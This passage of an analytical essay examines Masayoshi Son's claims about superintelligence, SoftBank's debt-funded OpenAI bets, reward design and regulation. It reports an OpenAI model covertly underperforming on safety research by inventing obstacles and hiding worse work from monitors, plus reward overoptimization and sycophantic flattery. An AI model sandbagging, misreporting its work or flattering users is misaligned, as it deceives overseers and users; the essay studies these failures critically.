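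That makes about $1.2 trillion in two years. If spending never rose again, the total for 2025 to 2035 would be just under $8 trillion. Fortune (2026) reported that the consulting firm McKinsey expects the world to spend $6.7 trillion on data centers by 2030. Some of this money goes to ordinary computing and, in Amazon's case, to warehouses, but Son was probably right that $9 trillion was "maybe too small".

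It is less clear whether the companies can keep this up. Epoch AI calculated in June that the capital expenditure of the four companies above and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, further growth in spending would depend on savings, borrowing or selling new shares. The computing certainly has customers. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth for leading AI developers.

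### SoftBank's own stake

SoftBank has raised its investment in OpenAI from $500 million in October 2024 to $64.6 billion, for a stake of about 13%, according to Singh's *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*. At the end of September 2026, SoftBank still had $10 billion of the investment to pay and valued its stake at $99.6 billion, a paper gain of $45 billion.

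SoftBank is also building for OpenAI. In January 2025, Son stood beside President Trump and promised to start deploying $100 billion for Stargate immediately and to reach $500 billion within four years. By April 2026, Stargate had 0.3 GW running in Abilene, Texas, and six more American sites under construction. Epoch AI projected more than 9 GW by 2029. The largest SoftBank project is a planned 8 GW complex in Ohio, which SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is to own and lease to OpenAI for 20 years.

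Most of this is paid for with borrowed money. The largest loan is an unsecured $40 billion bridge loan (short-term credit that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term financing), due in March 2027, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SoftBank Secures $40 Billion Loan to Boost OpenAI Investments*. In September 2026, SoftBank borrowed another $11.9 billion from about 20 banks, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). The same month, it announced its largest bond issue, ¥1.76 trillion in foreign currencies, to pay for the last $10 billion of OpenAI shares, according to News On Japan's *SoftBank Expands AI Investments With 1.76 Trillion Yen Bond Issue*.

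Lenders were warier of OpenAI's shares. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* that a $10 billion loan against the stake stalled until SoftBank offered a company guarantee. Singh writes that under the version SoftBank eventually signed, a large enough fall in the value of the shares can oblige it to put up more cash or repay early. SoftBank also needs the rent OpenAI pays as a tenant, so trouble at OpenAI would threaten both that income and the shares SoftBank has borrowed against.

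SoftBank's finances were under strain in July to September 2026. According to 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损70亿美元，数据中心与融资成本施压* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report, SoftBank raised $56.5 billion, a quarterly record, and lost ¥1.1 trillion (about $7 billion). Its financing costs more than doubled to ¥462 billion. It lost $3.7 billion on advance payments for data-center equipment after its plans changed, though it may recover up to $2.1 billion through future purchases. It also increased its loan against Arm shares to about $25 billion.

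In its defense, SoftBank says its assets are worth far more than its debts. SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review* sets out its policy of keeping debt below 25% of the value of its holdings in normal times and 35% in extraordinary ones. Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q1 2027 earnings summary* puts the ratio at 13.0% in the results SoftBank published in August. That is comfortable, but it predates the record quarter of borrowing, and the ratio would double if the holdings lost half their value. SoftBank's own shares had nearly halved between early June and November.

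### Five trillion dollars a year

Son raised his estimate at SoftBank World on 14 July 2026, saying AI would need $5 trillion of investment *every year* by 2040, according to AsiaOne's *SoftBank's Son says AI will need $6.4t per year by 2040* (2026), a Reuters story with a headline in Singapore dollars. He also predicted that AI data centers would need 3 terawatts (3,000 GW) of power by then, and called the cost a "rounding error" if AI revenue made up 20% of world GDP. He had conceded a figure of 5% to pessimists in 2024, and had already raised it to 10% within 10 to 15 years in an interview with TIME.

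Son did not explain where the $5 trillion or the 20% came from, and the new numbers fit together less well than the old ones. At $50 billion a gigawatt, 3 terawatts would cost $150 trillion, or thirty years of spending at $5 trillion a year. Brookings puts data centers' 415 TWh in 2024 at about 1.5% of the world's electricity, which implies average use of 3.2 terawatts. Son's 3 terawatts is therefore slightly less than the world already uses, though he said it was 1.8 times current power consumption. If world GDP kept growing at the rate his $180 trillion requires, 20% of it in 2040 would be about $45 trillion. Five trillion is 11% of that, which is affordable but too large to be a rounding error.

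*‘Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward’* (Ono, 2026) reports that Son called it "absurd" to ask whether AI is a bubble, and likened such doubts to questioning the use of cars and planes. He had earlier given a better answer in Riyadh, where he said that the dot-com bubble burst because people's expectations had run ahead of the real value, which was still coming, and that the internet later became bigger than ever. This is a good reason to believe in AI, but not to believe that its investors are safe. According to The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040*, SoftBank briefly became Japan's most valuable listed company in 2026, for the first time since February 2000. Son was right about the internet, but SoftBank's shares still fell by roughly 90% shortly after that earlier peak.

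## Would cost, regulation and a friendly goal keep it safe?

Son sees the enormous cost of ASI as a business opportunity, and in Riyadh he argued that it would also keep the technology away from people who want to do harm. He was also confident in October 2024 because he thought governments could regulate ASI as they regulate cars, and engineers could design AI agents whose greatest reward is a person's happiness. The published accounts give only a few sentences on each reason.

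### Money as a barrier

Quest asked how anyone could stop a country or a lone actor from building AI to hurt people. According to Wallstreetcn's transcript, Son replied that 1% of people are bad and 99% are good, and that the bad ones don't have the hundreds of billions of dollars it would take to build a malicious superintelligence.

He has a point. Only a few companies can afford the chips for the most advanced models, and a data center that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide. A government that wants to inspect the work, or halt it, knows where to go. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly partly because making the material for them takes large and expensive plants. (Son's answer skips half of Quest's question, though, since some governments can raise hundreds of billions.)

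But unlike a bomb, a trained model is easy to copy. It is a file of parameters, and anyone who downloads or steals it avoids the cost of training. Running it also keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that pace, a job that needs $1 million of computing today would cost about $77,000 in a year and less than $500 in three.

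People also don't have to wait long for a model they can download. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months. The gap could grow if whoever builds ASI keeps its parameters secret. But at present, each new level of ability reaches everyone within a year, including Son's 1%, which would be about 80 million people.

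On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people who pair automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. None of these attackers needed hundreds of billions of dollars. The agency added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This is reassuring about current models but less so about ASI, which by Son's definition should be able to find attacks that nobody has thought to guard against.

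### Good people can build a bad system

Son's answer also assumes that a dangerous AI needs a bad person behind it. Developers score a model's outputs and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely, rather than writing its aims in directly, and more than one aim can earn the same scores. For example, one model might aim to give correct answers and another to give answers the grader will believe. As long as the grader catches every mistake, the two behave identically. They behave differently only when the work is too hard for the grader to check, as one would expect with a machine much smarter than its makers.

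OpenAI, SoftBank's largest AI investment, reported unintended behavior by its GPT-6 Astra model in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). During some safety research, staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles without disclosing that it was doing worse work. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the instructions described the work as research into making AI more capable, and about 10% when they described it as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

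OpenAI found that the drop went along with ethical doubts on the model's part, so malice does not seem to have been the cause. The company said that for many such tasks, like teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right. Losing a third of the output on some coding tasks is also far from a catastrophe. But nobody at OpenAI wanted this behavior, the company's monitors mostly missed it, and its researchers could not find the exact cause. They found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

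It still matters who builds ASI, because a well-meaning developer looks for such faults and publishes them, as OpenAI did, and a criminal gang would not. But even if Son's 99% are all as good as he thinks, they also need to understand the systems they have built.

### Happiness as the reward

In Tokyo, Son proposed that AI agents should aim to make their owners happy. Engineers could design them to understand people's emotions, he said, according to Bloomberg. This is a good intention, and much better than rewarding agents most for the time their owners spend looking at advertisements.

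Happiness is hard to use as a reward in AI training because a reward is a number and no instrument measures happiness directly. Engineers have to use something they can measure, such as ratings, smiles or how often a person comes back. Suppose the measured score is true happiness plus an error, and the two vary independently on bell curves of the same width. If an agent picks the highest-scoring of many possible actions, on average half of that high score will come from happiness and half from error. If a few actions produce enormous errors, for instance by tampering with the measurement, a more powerful search will mostly find those actions, and the person may be no happier.

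Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested the general problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one AI model as a stand-in for the human judge, trained a second to imitate its ratings, and then optimized a third to get high ratings from the imitator. The imitator's ratings kept rising, but the judge's rose at first and then fell. Results were better when the imitator was larger or had been trained on more ratings. This is the best evidence for Son's idea, because an agent that really understood emotions would have a better measure to work with, though it would also be very good at flattery.

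ChatGPT has already shown how this can go wrong. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made it excessively agreeable, and three days later began to withdraw it. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been holding flattery in check. The updated model validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users in a small trial had liked it, so it had made them happy in Son's sense, at least when they rated it.

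Son's agents would negotiate prices with one another, and an agent rewarded most for its owner's happiness would have little incentive to be fair to the other person. The bad people in his 1% would also have agents, which would be rewarded most for making them happy. An agent therefore needs some standard besides its owner's happiness. By June 2026, Son was asking for one in a letter to investors, which said that ASI must operate "in harmony with human reason and morality". He did not say whose morality, or how engineers would check that a system had learned it.

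### Rules of the road

Son said in Riyadh that ASI could be very dangerous without regulation. He compared it to cars, which also benefit humanity and have rules, but said almost nothing about what the regulation should contain.

He gave more detail in an interview for the investment firm Blackstone, published in October 2026. According to Wallstreetcn's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*, which gives his answers in Chinese, he argued that AI needs rules and manners like those for driving, such as the rules against drunk driving and running red lights and the rule that everyone keeps to one side of the road. He said that people should not use AI for cyberattacks, that defenders should use technology to stop those who do, and that developers should teach agents what bad behavior is, so that the agents become good-hearted as well as powerful.

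These are all rules for drivers. Car makers must also meet safety standards before they can sell a car, and Son named no equivalent for AI developers. He did not say who would write the rules, whether anyone would test a model before release, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The comparison with cars has some merit. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, about 5.5 people died on US roads per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966, the year Congress let the federal government set safety standards for cars. By 2023 the rate was about 1.3. Better roads and hospitals explain some of the drop, but the rules clearly helped, and they did so without requiring a perfectly safe car.

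However, well over a million Americans had died on the roads before Congress acted. Regulators could learn from those accidents because each one killed only a few people and the country could still pass laws in response. An accident with ASI might not be so limited. Inspectors also understood cars, yet Volkswagen fooled them for years with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas GPT-6 Astra's underperformance came out of training without anyone choosing it, and its developer's own monitors mostly missed it.

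### Fish, pets and the highest form of life

Son's later remarks suggest that people would have little power to enforce any rules. In December 2025, he told South Korea's president that people would be like fish next to ASI, and he compared the relationship to that between people and their pets. "We try to make them happy," he said, and "we try to live in peace with them." He added that ASI "does not eat protein" and so has no need to eat anyone, SpaceDaily reported. President Lee laughed and said he was now a bit concerned.

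Lee had reason to be. People do treat many pets very well, which shows that a large gap in intelligence need not lead to cruelty. But owners decide where their pets live, whether they breed and often when they die. And most animals aren't pets. Humans have wiped out many species without wanting to eat them, usually by taking the land they lived on. ASI would not need protein, but it would need electricity and land for data centers, and Son himself estimates that AI data centers will need 1.8 times as much power by 2040 as the whole world uses now. Whether ASI left enough for everyone else would depend on its aims, so the comparison with pets only works if engineers have already worked out how to give it good ones.

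In his letter of 24 June 2026 Son sounded more reassuring. He wrote that he did not believe ASI would replace humans, and called it "a tool, a colleague, and a partner in our evolution". Twenty days later, in Tokyo, he predicted that by 2040 there would be 100 trillion AI agents, or about 12,500 for every person alive today, deciding, acting and communicating with one another without a human in the loop. According to The Next Web, he said that "the age when humans are the highest life form on earth will end" and that "it can't be stopped". In the same speech he was impatient with objectors, saying that "those who refuse to evolve are closing down their world" (Newsday, 2026).

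It is hard to see how something can be both a tool and a higher form of life than its user. A generous reading is that Son was describing what he hopes ASI will be in the letter, and how powerful he expects it to be in the speech. On that reading, people would remain its users only because ASI was willing to let them.

### Kyoto, and the case for speed

On 4 October 2026 Son told an audience in Kyoto that superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous". He said countries would have to build trust to control the threat, because "We don't have any more luxury of having human fight against human." Constantin's *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands* (2026) reports that Bloomberg called the remark uncharacteristic. In the remarks she quotes, Son offered no plan for this cooperation. He was speaking beside Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science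 adviser, who had come to launch a 17-country declaration on using AI for scientific research.

In the Blackstone interview, the host told Son that OpenAI itself had said the industry had not solved alignment (getting AI to pursue the aims its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at top speed, and asked whether he agreed. Son said he was not in favor of slowing down. He saw technical progress as the solution to such problems and thought the right course was to go all out with good intentions.

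He has a strong financial reason to think so. SoftBank shares fell 13.2% on 14 September 2026, after the heads of leading American AI developers warned that development needed to slow down for safety reasons, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *SoftBank and Kioxia Drop on US AI Warnings* (2026). But his argument should still be judged on its merits. Better AI helps defenders find and fix software weaknesses before attackers reach them, and researchers can't study the faults of advanced models until those models exist. If careful developers stopped and careless ones carried on, the world might well be worse off.

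More capable models aren't automatically safer. OpenAI's older model showed essentially no gap between safety research and other work, but its newer one showed a gap. In that case, progress created a problem in the research that is supposed to supply Son's solution.

Son's position has changed less than the reaction to Kyoto suggests. He had already called unregulated ASI very dangerous in 2024, and he still wants rules, good-hearted agents and development at full speed. But in Riyadh he expected a lack of money to stop bad actors, and in Kyoto he wanted governments to stop them together. The new answer is better because governments can at least try to control copying and misuse, which the cost of building ASI does not prevent. Cooperation also takes time, though, and on the forecast he gave CNBC in June, ASI could arrive within 20 months of the Kyoto speech. If governments need longer than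 that to build trust, going all out is the wrong way to help them.
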